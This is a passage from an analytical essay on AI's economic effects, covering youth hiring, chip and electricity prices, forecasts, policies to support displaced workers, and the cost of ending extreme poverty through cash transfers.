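Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The payroll study found a large effect on a small share of workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 percent of them were in exposed occupations in 2022. A 19 percent shortfall among these exposed young workers equals only about 1 percent of all jobs in the sample. The Budget Lab could easily miss a change that small in national employment.

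Employment among young people can fall without their unemployment rising. Researchers at the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight from outside the workforce into work. Someone outside the workforce, such as a student who stays on for a master's degree because few employers are hiring, does not count as unemployed.

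AI has probably contributed to weak hiring of young people in some office jobs, on top of a general slowdown. Smith (2026), in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, also from the Dallas Fed, concludes that AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people. Anthropic has reported tentative evidence of the same thing. So far the harm has fallen mostly on people trying to enter an occupation. Experienced workers have mostly avoided the lasting losses that follow a layoff, but fewer people may become experienced workers later.

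### Phones, electricity and scientific journals

AI also raises prices for people whose jobs it has not affected, because data centres, phones and computers all need memory chips. The market researcher IDC says that AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the world's memory capacity, according to a December 2026 report in Android Authority. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29 percent in 2026. It also expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Part of the rise in the average comes from manufacturers selling fewer cheap phones, so people who can only afford a cheap phone lose most. Prices should ease when manufacturers build more chip factories, but that takes years.

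Electricity costs have risen sharply in parts of the eastern United States. PJM, which runs the power grid for 13 states and Washington, D.C., uses auctions to pay power stations to be available when demand peaks. Its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculated that existing and planned data centres raised the cost of these payments for the year from June 2025 by $9.3 billion, from about $5.4 billion to $14.7 billion. The increase is roughly $140 for each of the 67 million people in the region, though businesses pay part of it and not all data centres run AI.

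Data centres raise electricity bills in some places but not others. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that prices had tended to rise less in American states where electricity demand grew faster, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. New data centres raise their neighbours' bills when demand grows faster than companies can build power stations and lines.

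Scientific publishing shows how AI can strain an institution by making its users more productive. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals review them, roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026. Moderators were seeing more papers with little substance, and on 1 October the site limited each person to two submissions a month. Times Higher Education reported in November that submissions rose anyway, to 42,152 in October.

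STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 meeting, up from about 800 for each of the previous two. Its organisers say AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They now require a video of an author explaining the work. Many of the extra papers may contain real discoveries, and reviewers may use AI too, but someone still has to work out which papers are worth reading.

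### What economists and forecasters expect

In July 2026 many economists signed *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), a statement organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. It warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and over "a vastly shorter time frame" (quoted in ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). It lists large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards as possible results. It calls for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people, but not for slowing AI down.

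More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed the warning at first. Two days later it had nearly 2,000 signatures, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories range from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and include executives at AI companies.

The statement has broad support, but it describes only what AI "may" and "could" do, which people with very different expectations can accept. Daron Acemoglu, who signed it according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*, has predicted that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Amodei, by contrast, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

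In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys expert predictions, asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) answered 2047. Both dates assume that AI will do so this century. Because they mark when AI would outperform these professionals in the last such occupation, AI could badly disrupt the job market earlier, while it still lags behind the best professionals in a few occupations.

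These dates may well be too late. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI's progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that AI would score only 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. It reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July.

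Forecasts of job losses have often been too high. Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had expected AI to displace more workers by now than it has. Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so he could still be right, but unemployment has not begun to rise towards the range he gave. Todd gives reason to expect faster progress in AI, but that doesn't mean jobs will disappear at the same speed.

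### Does a quiet start mean a gentle transition?

Suppose AI does 0.5 percent of all paid work this year, and that this share doubles every year while the total amount of work stays the same. In the fourth year, AI's share rises from 4 percent to 8 percent. That increase of 4 percentage points is the largest up to then, yet it is smaller than the 5 percent of workers who left by choice each year in the earlier example, so employers could adjust until then largely by not replacing people who leave. But in the seventh year, AI's share rises from 32 percent to 64 percent.

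The numbers are invented, and technologies rarely keep doubling once they are widespread. But an economist studying the third year would find weak hiring and few layoffs, much as economists do now. Small effects so far are weak evidence about later ones, because a slow transition and the early part of a fast one look alike. British hand spinners also saw little disruption at first, before their work disappeared, and disruption is similarly small at first in the model by Imas and colleagues.

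The data also lag behind the technology. The Danish records end in 2024 and Tucker's in mid-2025. Fairlie and Wu quote Marc Andreessen, an investor with money in AI, as saying that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs that companies were cutting. He was arguing that companies used AI as an excuse for layoffs, but if he is right about what AI could do, most of the existing research covers a period in which it could hardly have had large effects.

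In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the change to take decades. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from turning them into useful products and getting those products adopted. Adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws can change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Factories needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In 2024, around 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but by one estimate it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

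Even in Danish workplaces where employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them and provided training, only 28 percent of workers used one every day, though 93 percent had used one. $100 billion a year is less than 1 percent of what American employers pay their workers, although AI often does a job for much less than a person would charge.

However, electric motors may be a misleading comparison. AI runs on computers and phones that people already own, and recent systems can write the software and instructions a company needs to reorganise around them. Judging by the revenue figures, customers seem to be buying AI faster than most forecasters expected. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for hospitals, courts and schools, where rules and liability slow adoption, than for new companies that start with AI and have nothing to reorganise.

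If most of the economy takes decades to adopt AI, retirement and ordinary job changes could absorb much of the displacement of workers, which would weaken the case for slowing AI down. But developing it quickly would also bring smaller gains, because hospitals would take decades to deliver many of its medical benefits.

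## Can the harm be reduced without slowing AI down?

Governments could let AI spread at full speed and support the people it leaves worse off. Lehr and Restrepo would prefer this to taxing automation, provided the payments reached the right people. Existing programmes can replace much of a worker's lost income for a year or so, and they help some people back into work. But they rarely restore long-serving workers' previous earnings, and most depend on other jobs being available.

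### Is the technology to blame, or weak protection?

Similar shocks do more damage in some countries than in others, so the harm from a transition depends on more than the technology itself. Robots reduced employment in exposed American areas but not in German ones, and laid-off workers lose far less in Scandinavia than in southern Europe. Better protection for workers probably explains part of these gaps, though the countries also differ in their industries and in how easy it is to find work.

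Some of the harm remains even where workers are well protected. Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen (2012) followed Danish men who had held steady jobs until their workplace closed. Their death rate was about 80 percent higher than expected in the year of the closure and 11 percent higher over the following twenty years. Both figures are close to what Sullivan and von Wachter found in Pennsylvania. Denmark has free health care and some of the world's most generous unemployment benefits, so poverty and lost health insurance can't be the whole explanation.

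### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance generally pays a laid-off American about half of their old wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. States set their own rules and fund it mainly with payroll taxes on employers. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the Washington research and grant-making organisation Equitable Growth, describes large gaps in the system. Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop paying after 12 weeks. In 2022, almost three-quarters of unemployed people who might have qualified did not apply. Most freelancers don't qualify. Many new graduates don't either, because they have no earnings record, so the insurance largely misses the young people AI seems to have hurt most so far.

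Unemployment benefits help the people who get them. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel (2019) used bank records to show that household spending fell by about 12 percent in the month after benefits ran out. Jonathan Cylus and colleagues (2014) found that when unemployment rose, suicides increased less in states that paid higher benefits.

The usual objection is that benefits discourage people from looking for work. This is partly true, since people search harder and accept lower pay as their benefits near an end. The effect matters less when jobs are scarce, because an applicant who searches harder then mostly takes a job from someone else. Extended benefits did little to discourage job search during the Great Recession and the pandemic, according to research cited in Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026).

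Supporting people who lose their jobs would be affordable. If American unemployment rose from 4.2 to 10 percent, about 10 million more people would be out of work. Paying each of them $30,000 a year, half of a $60,000 wage, would cost $300 billion, or roughly 1 percent of national output. But these payments would cover only the gap between jobs, and the Pennsylvania workers' losses lasted for years after any benefits had stopped.

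### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. The United States offered it to workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade. It covered half the gap between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000 a year would have received $7,500 in the first year and $2,500 in the second.

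Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compared workers just above and just below the age limit for the insurance. According to Leibenluft's summary in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), they found that the insurance made people 8 to 17 percent more likely to have a job during the first two years and raised their total earnings over four years by $18,000. It also paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on other benefits. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

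Wage insurance helps if lower-paid jobs are available, because it makes people more willing to take them, but it pays nothing to someone who can't find one. It also covers little of a long-term loss. A worker whose pay falls by $15,000 a year for 20 years loses $300,000.

### Retraining

Wage insurance was one part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that also paid for up to three years of training and gave trainees longer unemployment benefits. Evaluations of the programme disagree sharply. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed people and estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. After four years, participants had nearly caught up with the comparison group but had not made up for the pay they missed while training.

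Four years is too short to capture later gains, and people who sign up for retraining may have worse prospects to begin with. In a 2018 paper, Hyman followed workers for longer and made a fairer comparison, using the fact that some government investigators approved far more applications than others. Hyman compared workers who happened to get a lenient investigator, and so were more likely to be retrained, with those who got a strict one. Hyman estimates that retraining raised earnings by $50,000 over ten years, at a cost of about $10,000 in lost pay during the course.

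I trust Hyman's method more than Mathematica's, but the gain in annual earnings that Hyman found had largely faded by the end of the decade. Hyman suggests this happened because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. If so, faster technological change would make the gains fade sooner.

Programmes for the general unemployed also have mixed results. In Mathematica's randomised evaluation of the main federal job-training programme, personal help from counsellors raised earnings modestly, but adding access to funded training made no clear difference within 30 months. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber (2018) reviewed more than 200 studies of employment programmes, mostly in rich countries. Average effects were close to zero at first and grew after two or three years, especially for training.

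The best American results come from courses designed around jobs that local employers are trying to fill. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) found large and lasting earnings gains in randomised trials of these courses. However, the courses screened applicants, and most participants were low-paid workers hoping to move up, who had no long career to replace.

A longer education can do more. Anders Humlum, Jakob Munch and Pernille Plato studied Danes who could no longer do physical work after an accident. Those who took a degree later earned 25 percent more than before the injury, and the public subsidy paid for itself about four times over. But they earned more by moving into office and professional work, which is now the most exposed to AI.

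Trade Adjustment Assistance also reached few of the people it was meant for. At first, workers had to prove that imports caused by trade agreements were the main reason they lost their jobs, and officials approved no applications for more than six years. Later rules were looser, but from 2004 to 2006 the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in that decade. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. Proving that AI caused a particular layoff would be even harder, so Leibenluft recommends making most support available to all displaced workers, regardless of why they lost their jobs.

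### The Danish combination

Danish employers can dismiss staff fairly easily. Workers who belong to an unemployment fund can then receive up to 90 percent of their old pay for two years, though a cap means most get much less. In return they must meet counsellors, apply for jobs and take part in training. In the late 2010s Denmark spent close to 2 percent of national output on this kind of help, compared with about 0.1 percent in the United States.

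In 2005 and 2006, two Danish counties randomly assigned some newly unemployed people to an early job-search course and frequent meetings. Brian Krogh Graversen and Jan van Ours (2008) found that participants went back to work about 30 percent faster. Pieter Gautier and colleagues (2018) found that other unemployed people in the same counties had become slower to find work. Part of the programme's effect was to put participants ahead of other job seekers. Gautier and colleagues estimate that offering it to everyone would have left Danes worse off.

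The Danish system works well when a factory closes and nearby employers are hiring, but mass displacement would be a serious problem for it. If half the country were looking for work, better job-search courses would mostly change who got the vacancies, though the generous benefits would still be worth having.

### Unconditional cash

The largest recent American trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Sam Altman helped fund it. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payments led people to work about 1.3 fewer hours a week and earn roughly $1,500 less a year, not counting the payments. Stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but both effects were gone by the second.

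Finland's trial is closer to the situation of displaced workers. In 2017 and 2018 it paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept if they found a job. The payments did not change how much they worked in the first year, even though they now gained far more money by working. Recipients reported better wellbeing than other unemployed people, but fewer than a third of recipients answered the survey. In a German trial that ended in 2024, 107 people received €1,200 a month for three years. They worked as much as before and were more satisfied with their lives.

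So cash does not make most people stop working, but it also does little to get them into work. These trials are weak evidence of how a permanent income would affect people whose occupations have disappeared, because the payments were temporary and jobs were plentiful where the participants lived.

A basic income would reach graduates, carers and freelancers, and no official would have to decide why someone was out of work. However, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) calculate in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that giving every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. That is about 17 times the cost of the unemployment benefits in the earlier example.

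### What money does not replace

In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The villagers had more free time, but they borrowed half as many library books as before, and the men walked more slowly. They were also very poor, so the study could not separate the effects of losing work from those of losing pay.

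A more recent experiment separated the effect of work from the effect of pay. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) offered Rohingya refugees in a Bangladeshi camp either paid work or the same kind of payment without work. Work improved their mental wellbeing far more than cash did, and two-thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a while without pay. But the refugees were barred from most other activity, so they may have valued work unusually highly.

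In 2020 Austria's public employment service began guaranteeing a job to every long-term unemployed person in the municipality that contains Marienthal. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that the roughly 60 participants gained income, security, a daily routine, social contact and a better sense of their social standing. Their physical health did not change. The scheme cost about as much per person as keeping them unemployed.

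Some of the harm of being out of work seems to come from social expectations. Long-term unemployed Germans become much happier with their lives when they reach retirement, although only other people's expectations of them change. If most people stopped working, being out of work might carry less shame, but expectations may change more slowly than the job market.

Ties to a place are harder to protect. Most workers displaced by Chinese imports stayed where they were, so a moving allowance would have helped them little. The United States has also done little to help towns themselves. After its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, one federal programme for communities that lost jobs took more than three years to start paying out and received less than $45 million in total.

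### The proposals of 2026

Brookings observes that American politicians barely discussed how to manage AI's effects on work until this year. There are now many proposals, and they differ a good deal in how quickly they could help.

The fastest option would be to extend unemployment insurance, because the system already exists. In October Senator Ron Wyden introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which would set national minimum standards, cover more kinds of worker, and pay benefits for 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). A national rate of 8.5 percent would mean about 7 million more people out of work than in September. If displacement came within a few years, the bill would give many families another six months of benefits. It would help less in a slump like the present one,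 where firms hire fewer young people and overall unemployment hardly changes.

The think tank Third Way proposes a guaranteed minimum benefit, payments that automatically last longer when layoffs jump, and federal wage insurance. Automatic rules would avoid the months that Congress usually spends debating. State computer systems might still cause delays, as they did in the pandemic.

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for improving the ordinary response to economic shocks, because nobody knows which workers AI will hurt. For example, ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that nobody should train as a radiologist, but radiologists are now in greater demand than ever.

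Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. The idea is workable, since Danish unions have long had close ties to the country's unemployment funds. But American union membership is at a historic low, and building such a system would take years.

Congressman Greg Casar, writing in The American Prospect, proposes a tax on AI that pays directly for new jobs. The rate would rise or fall to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. Casar accepts that the tax might slow AI down and considers this partly an advantage. Large-scale public employment has a precedent. Two American programmes of the 1930s each employed about 3 million people out of a labour force of 50 million, and the same share today would be about 10 million each. Dynan and colleagues think construction now needs too much skill and equipment for such programmes,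 and suggest care for children and the elderly instead.

Anthropic ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. With unemployment at about 5 percent, it favours wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts for every American, partly funded with shares in AI companies. At about 10 percent, it would add longer unemployment benefits, and monthly payments for people whose benefits have run out or who have never found a first job. If unemployment rose above any past peak, it lists options such as a basic income without endorsing one. The accounts would do little in a fast transition, because $1,000 invested at 7 percent a year grows to only $1,400 in five years.

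Anthropic also says it would back rules for all firms to manage the pace of displacement if disruption outpaced the economy's ability to adapt. A company that makes its money from AI has reason to prefer almost any other remedy, so this is a notable admission that supporting displaced workers might not be enough.

In November, Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argued that uncertainty about the speed and scale of job losses is no excuse for failing to enact policies that can help workers today. Leibenluft's March study for the same organisation called for support that matches the size of the disruption, arrives quickly and lets workers choose their own path. The record of Trade Adjustment Assistance supports acting early, because a scheme that takes six years to approve its first applicant would miss a fast transition.

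### Paying for support when wages fall

Insurance funded by taxes on wages works as long as most people have wages. Suppose a single tax on wages pays everyone out of work half what they used to earn. If *u* is the share of workers without a job, the tax rate has to be 0.5 × *u* / (1 − *u*). It has to be higher if competition from AI reduces the wages of people who keep their jobs.

| Share out of work | Tax needed if wages hold up | Tax needed if wages fall by a third |
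|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| 30% | 21% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |

These rates come on top of the taxes that pay for schools, pensions and everything else. A government can borrow to get through a short shock, but if the jobs never come back, it needs to tax something other than wages.

If AI makes the economy much larger, there should be plenty to tax, but the United States taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work. Dynan and colleagues model a future in which AI makes American output 35 percent higher after 30 years and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. They assume that the government collects about 15 cents of each extra dollar, compared with 26 cents if the income went to well-off people in the usual mixture of wages and profits. Federal debt ends up lower than it would have been without AI by 49 percent of national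 output, compared with 94 percent under the usual mixture. So even if all the extra income goes to capital, the government is better off than without AI, before it spends anything on the people who have lost their jobs. A fast transition would bring those costs sooner than in this 30-year scenario.

Raising existing taxes on profits and capital gains is the simplest remedy, but it discourages investment, and investors can move their money abroad. A tax on consumption is harder to escape because owners pay it when they spend their profits. But poor people pay it too, unless the first part of everyone's spending is exempt. A tax on AI use would raise money from the source of the disruption but, like a temporary tax on automation, would slow adoption.

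Governments could also own shares in AI companies. Alaska invests some of its oil revenue in a public fund and has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that the payments did not reduce total employment. Dynan and colleagues point out that a later government would find it harder to give up shares than to cut a tax, and that companies can avoid taxes more easily than they can avoid paying one shareholder while paying the rest. But a government has to acquire the shares first, and if it waits until AI companies are making enormous profits, the price will already reflect them.

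### Countries with few AI companies

All of this assumes that the profits arise where the government can tax them. More than 1.7 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other services for foreign firms. If an American bank replaces its Manila call centre with an American AI system, the Philippines loses the wages and the taxes on them, while the profits go to companies in the United States. The bank may then buy nothing in the Philippines, which would leave no sale to tax either.

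A country has more options when its own residents are the customers. The Philippines has charged its 12 percent sales tax on foreign digital services since 2025, and this would cover AI subscriptions. But the tax is small compared with the revenue it replaces. If a local firm replaces a clerk who earned $6,000 and paid $900 in taxes and contributions with a $1,500 AI service, the government collects $180 instead of $900. It may recover some of the difference if the firm makes larger profits, and people gain from cheaper services.

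Rich countries without AI companies can buy shares in other countries' firms, as Norway has done with its oil money. Poorer governments have little to invest, and many have no system for paying people who lose their jobs. Only 52 percent of the world's population has any form of social protection, according to figures from the International Labour Organization that Anthropic cites. A clerk in a poor country who loses her job to AI may not get even the inadequate, short-term help that an American clerk might.

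## Could extreme poverty be ended without transformative AI?

The most direct way to end extreme poverty is to give poor people enough money to live above the poverty line, which requires no new technology. The poverty gap, the total amount by which everyone below the line falls short of it, was 0.08 percent of world output in 2023, measured against the World Bank's older line of $2.15 a day. Ending extreme poverty this way would cost more than that, because no government knows who is poor and by how much.

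### Why a programme costs several times the gap

Imagine a village of 100 people where the poverty line is $3 a day. An official can see roofs but not incomes. Of the 50 people living under thatch, 10 consume $2.00 a day, 10 consume $2.80, and 30 are above the line. Of the 50 living under tin, 2 consume $2.00 and 48 are above the line. The poverty gap is $14 a day.

| What the official does | Cost per day | People still poor |
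|---|---|---|
| Pays each poor person exactly what they lack (impossible) | $14 | 0 |
| Pays $1 to everyone under thatch | $50 | 2 |
| Pays $1 to everyone | $100 | 0 |
| Pays everyone a basic income of $3 | $300 | 0 |

Paying everyone who lives under a thatched roof costs $50, about four times the $12 of the poverty gap that it closes. Some of the money goes to people who were never poor, and some poor people receive a dollar when they lacked only 20 cents. Reaching the last two poor people costs another $50, because they can't be distinguished from their 48 better-off neighbours, who must be paid too.

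People who expect a payment have a reason to understate their income, so governments estimate living standards from things they can check, such as building materials and family size. The usual methods work badly. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) cites a study of nine African countries in which a basic version of these methods missed about 72 percent of poor households, and about 37 percent of the households it selected were not poor.

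### The bill for the world

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of the best achievable programme. The researchers used surveys that record families' consumption and characteristics an official could verify. They trained neural networks on part of each survey to estimate how consumption varies among households with similar characteristics. They then chose the payments that would leave the smallest poverty gap for a given budget, and tested them on households not used in the training.

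An extra dollar reduces the gap only if the person receiving it is still poor, so the money should go first to whichever kind of household has the largest share of people below the line. This leads to a simple rule:

*Payment to a kind of household = poverty line − the consumption level that only a share α of such households fall below*

If the result is negative, the household gets nothing. A bigger budget allows a smaller α, which leaves fewer people in poverty. In the village, the first 20 cents go to people with thatched roofs because 40 percent of them are poor. The next 80 cents also go to them because 20 percent of them are still poor, compared with 4 percent of people with tin roofs.

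A revision from September, *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), covers more countries:

| | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 23 | 34 |
| Share of the world's extreme poor | 50% | 76% |
| Poverty rate before the payments | 12% | 13% |
| Cost of cutting it to 1% in each country | $170 billion a year | $211 billion a year |
| Cost compared with the reduction in the poverty gap | 5.5 times | 4.0 times |
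| Cost compared with a basic income of $2.15 a day | 19% | 19% |
| Cost of cutting the world rate to 1% | $318 billion a year | $304 billion a year |
| The same, as a share of world output | 0.3% | 0.28% |

The multiple is probably lower in the revision because it added very poor countries, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where 84 percent of people were below the line. Less money goes to people above the line in countries where almost everyone is poor.

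Both totals use the $2.15 line. Under the current $3.00 line, the cost in the 34 countries rises by 64 percent, to $347 billion. If the cost rose in the same proportion elsewhere, the world total would be about $500 billion a year, or a little under half a percent of world output. Even then, 1 percent of the world's population, about 80 million people, would still be extremely poor. Reaching all of them would require something close to a universal basic income.

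Paul Niehaus, one of the economists behind the estimate, tells people who ask that their share of the cost of ending extreme poverty is 0.3 percent of their income, or $135 a year for an American earning $45,000 (Levitt 2026, *What a Moonshot to End Extreme Poverty Would Cost*). That assumes people everywhere pay the same share. If only OECD countries, which are mostly rich, paid, it would be 0.47 percent, or about $210. The total is affordable, but it is more than all the foreign aid those countries gave in 2023 ($223 billion), and aid has fallen since.

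### Countries at war

The estimate is least reliable for some of the places where poverty will be hardest to end. The sample excludes Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan because the researchers could not find reliable exchange rates. The survey of Sudan dates from 2009, before the current war there, and the survey of Yemen dates from 2014, before most of that country's war. Household surveys also tend to miss people in refugee camps, though providing a full basic income to every refugee and displaced person would raise the worldwide cost only from 0.28 to 0.32 percent of output.

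Cash payments are possible even during a war. The World Bank and UNICEF organised them for about 1.4 million households during Yemen's civil war. But armed groups can tax or divert the money, and cash cannot buy food that fighting has kept from the market.

Poor countries could not pay for such programmes alone. The payments would cost an average of 16 percent of national output in the 34 countries, while foreign aid to them averaged 7 percent of output in 2023. Most of the difference would have to come from abroad.

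### Would prices rise?

If a village receives a lot of money and no extra goods, traders may charge more. The best test of this took place in western Kenya between 2014 and 2017, when the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in villages chosen at random from a group of 653. In the peak year, the payments equalled over 15 percent of the recipient villages' output. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) found that prices rose by 0.1 percent on average, and by less than 1 percent even when payments peaked.

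Families that received nothing were spending 13 percent more 18 months after the payments began, mostly because they earned more in wages. Each dollar of aid raised local output and income by about $2.50. Egger and colleagues suggest that businesses had spare capacity. The average non-farm business served 1.9 customers an hour, so its owner could sell more without hiring anyone. Later work on the same trial found that the money also nearly halved infant deaths.

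Niehaus, who worked on both the Kenya trial and the cost estimate, co-founded GiveDirectly. Because the villages were chosen at random, his connection to the charity could not easily have distorted the main results. But the area suited cash transfers, because a main road to the port of Mombasa let traders restock easily. In remote parts of the Philippines, Deon Filmer and colleagues found that cash transfers raised the price of fresh protein-rich foods such as eggs, and that more children in families outside the programme were stunted as a result. In remote areas like these, a national programme would have to supply food as well as money, or pay enough people that few are left outside it.

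The Kenyan payments were also less than 0.1 percent of the country's output, too little to affect the exchange rate. With aid worth 16 percent of output, donors would have to buy enough local currency to push up its value. One estimate that the September revision cites implies that buying currency worth 1 percent of a country's output raises its real exchange rate by 1.4 to 1.7 percent. At that rate, aid worth 16 percent of output would raise it by 22 to 27 percent. The estimate can't be reliably extrapolated that far, and the effect would be smaller if people spent much of the money on imports. But a stronger currency makes exports harder to sell, so a programme that ended extreme poverty could put some factory workers out of a job.

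In *End of extreme poverty*, Kharas, Faye and colleagues (2026) accept that nobody has tested these effects at national scale. They propose a trial in one willing country, costing donors about $1 billion a year for five years. Faye has a possible conflict of interest because he runs GiveDirectly, which might well be hired to carry out the trial, but a trial is still the obvious way to test the effects.

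### Do the gains last?

The $304 billion is a yearly cost. A fund earning 5 percent a year would need about $6 trillion to pay it forever. The cost would fall if recipients invested some of the money and no longer needed help.

A review of 72 programmes, which Kharas and colleagues summarise, found that unconditional cash increased income, school enrolment and food security on average and did not discourage work. People tend to invest lump sums and spend monthly payments. Long-term results are more mixed:

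- In Uganda, Christopher Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez followed young people who received grants of about $400 to start a trade. They earned 38 percent more than others after four years, but the others had caught up after nine.
- In Nairobi, young women who received a business grant were still 10 percentage points more likely to be self-employed in the sixth year, but their incomes were no higher.
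- In the Kenyan villages, recipients and their neighbours were still spending more up to seven years later, according to early results that GiveDirectly has described but not yet published.
- In West Bengal, Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Garima Sharma followed very poor families who received livestock, a small allowance and regular visits. Their gains in consumption grew for seven years and were still there after ten.

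The Indian result is the most encouraging and the best documented. The gains lasted partly because the cash and livestock helped families move into well-paid jobs that already existed, often by sending someone to a city. A donor could reasonably expect some recipients to leave poverty for good, but should plan to keep paying many of the others until their economies grow.

Most of the past reduction in extreme poverty came from economic growth rather than aid. The number of extremely poor people fell by 1.1 billion between 1990 and 2015, mainly because people in fast-growing countries found better jobs and farmed more productively. A country that relied on transfers alone would have fewer hungry people, but it would still need to build roads and train doctors.

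### Enough for everyone?

Three dollars a day is a very low standard. Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan's *How Much Growth Is Required to Achieve Good Lives for All?* (2024) considers a higher one that includes adequate housing, nutritious food, health care, schooling, transport, a fridge and a phone. It estimates that providing this for 8.5 billion people would take about 30 percent of the energy and materials the world now uses.

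Their figure assumes efficient technology and production organised around needs, with rich countries making fewer inessential goods. It is an estimate of how little would be enough if the world shared it evenly. It does not show that poor people could reach this standard while everyone else carried on as before, let alone how a government would make these changes.

Helping only the poorest would take much less redistribution. The study's energy estimate, from Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues (2020), allows about 15 gigajoules per person each year, less than a third of today's world average. Supplying that to 800 million people would take about 3 percent of the energy that consumers now use. Extreme poverty therefore doesn't persist for lack of physical resources, although building power stations and homes for the poorest would take years.

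### Amodei's hopes and doubts

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what he calls a dream scenario, in which poor countries' economies grow by 20 percent a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's advice, and half from new technology spreading by itself, as mobile phones did. He thinks this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person within 5 to 10 years.

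His arithmetic is a little optimistic even if his assumptions hold. African output per person is about $2,000 a year, and China's is about $13,000. If Africa's population stayed the same, growth of 20 percent a year would raise its output per person to $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten. With the population growing by about 2.5 percent a year, reaching China's level would take roughly 12 years.

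Ending extreme poverty requires much less. The average person below the $3.00 line consumes $1.95 a day and needs 54 percent more to reach it. If poor people's consumption grew as fast as the economy, that increase would take 43 years at 1 percent annual growth per person, 9 years at 5 percent and about 3 years at 17 percent. Several East Asian countries have sustained growth of 5 percent or more for decades without AI. The difficulty is achieving such growth in countries that have hardly grown at all.

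Amodei is less confident about this than about medicine. He notes that intelligence cannot easily overcome the constraints people place on an economy, and that corruption and poverty reinforce each other. He also doubts that governments will, or should, hand economic policy over to an AI. These are serious problems for the half of the growth he envisions that depends on better decisions. Better advice would do little to change the mind of a finance minister who knows a policy is bad but profits from it. It would help most where a government wants growth but lacks expertise, which is probably less common in the fragile states where poverty is now concentrated.

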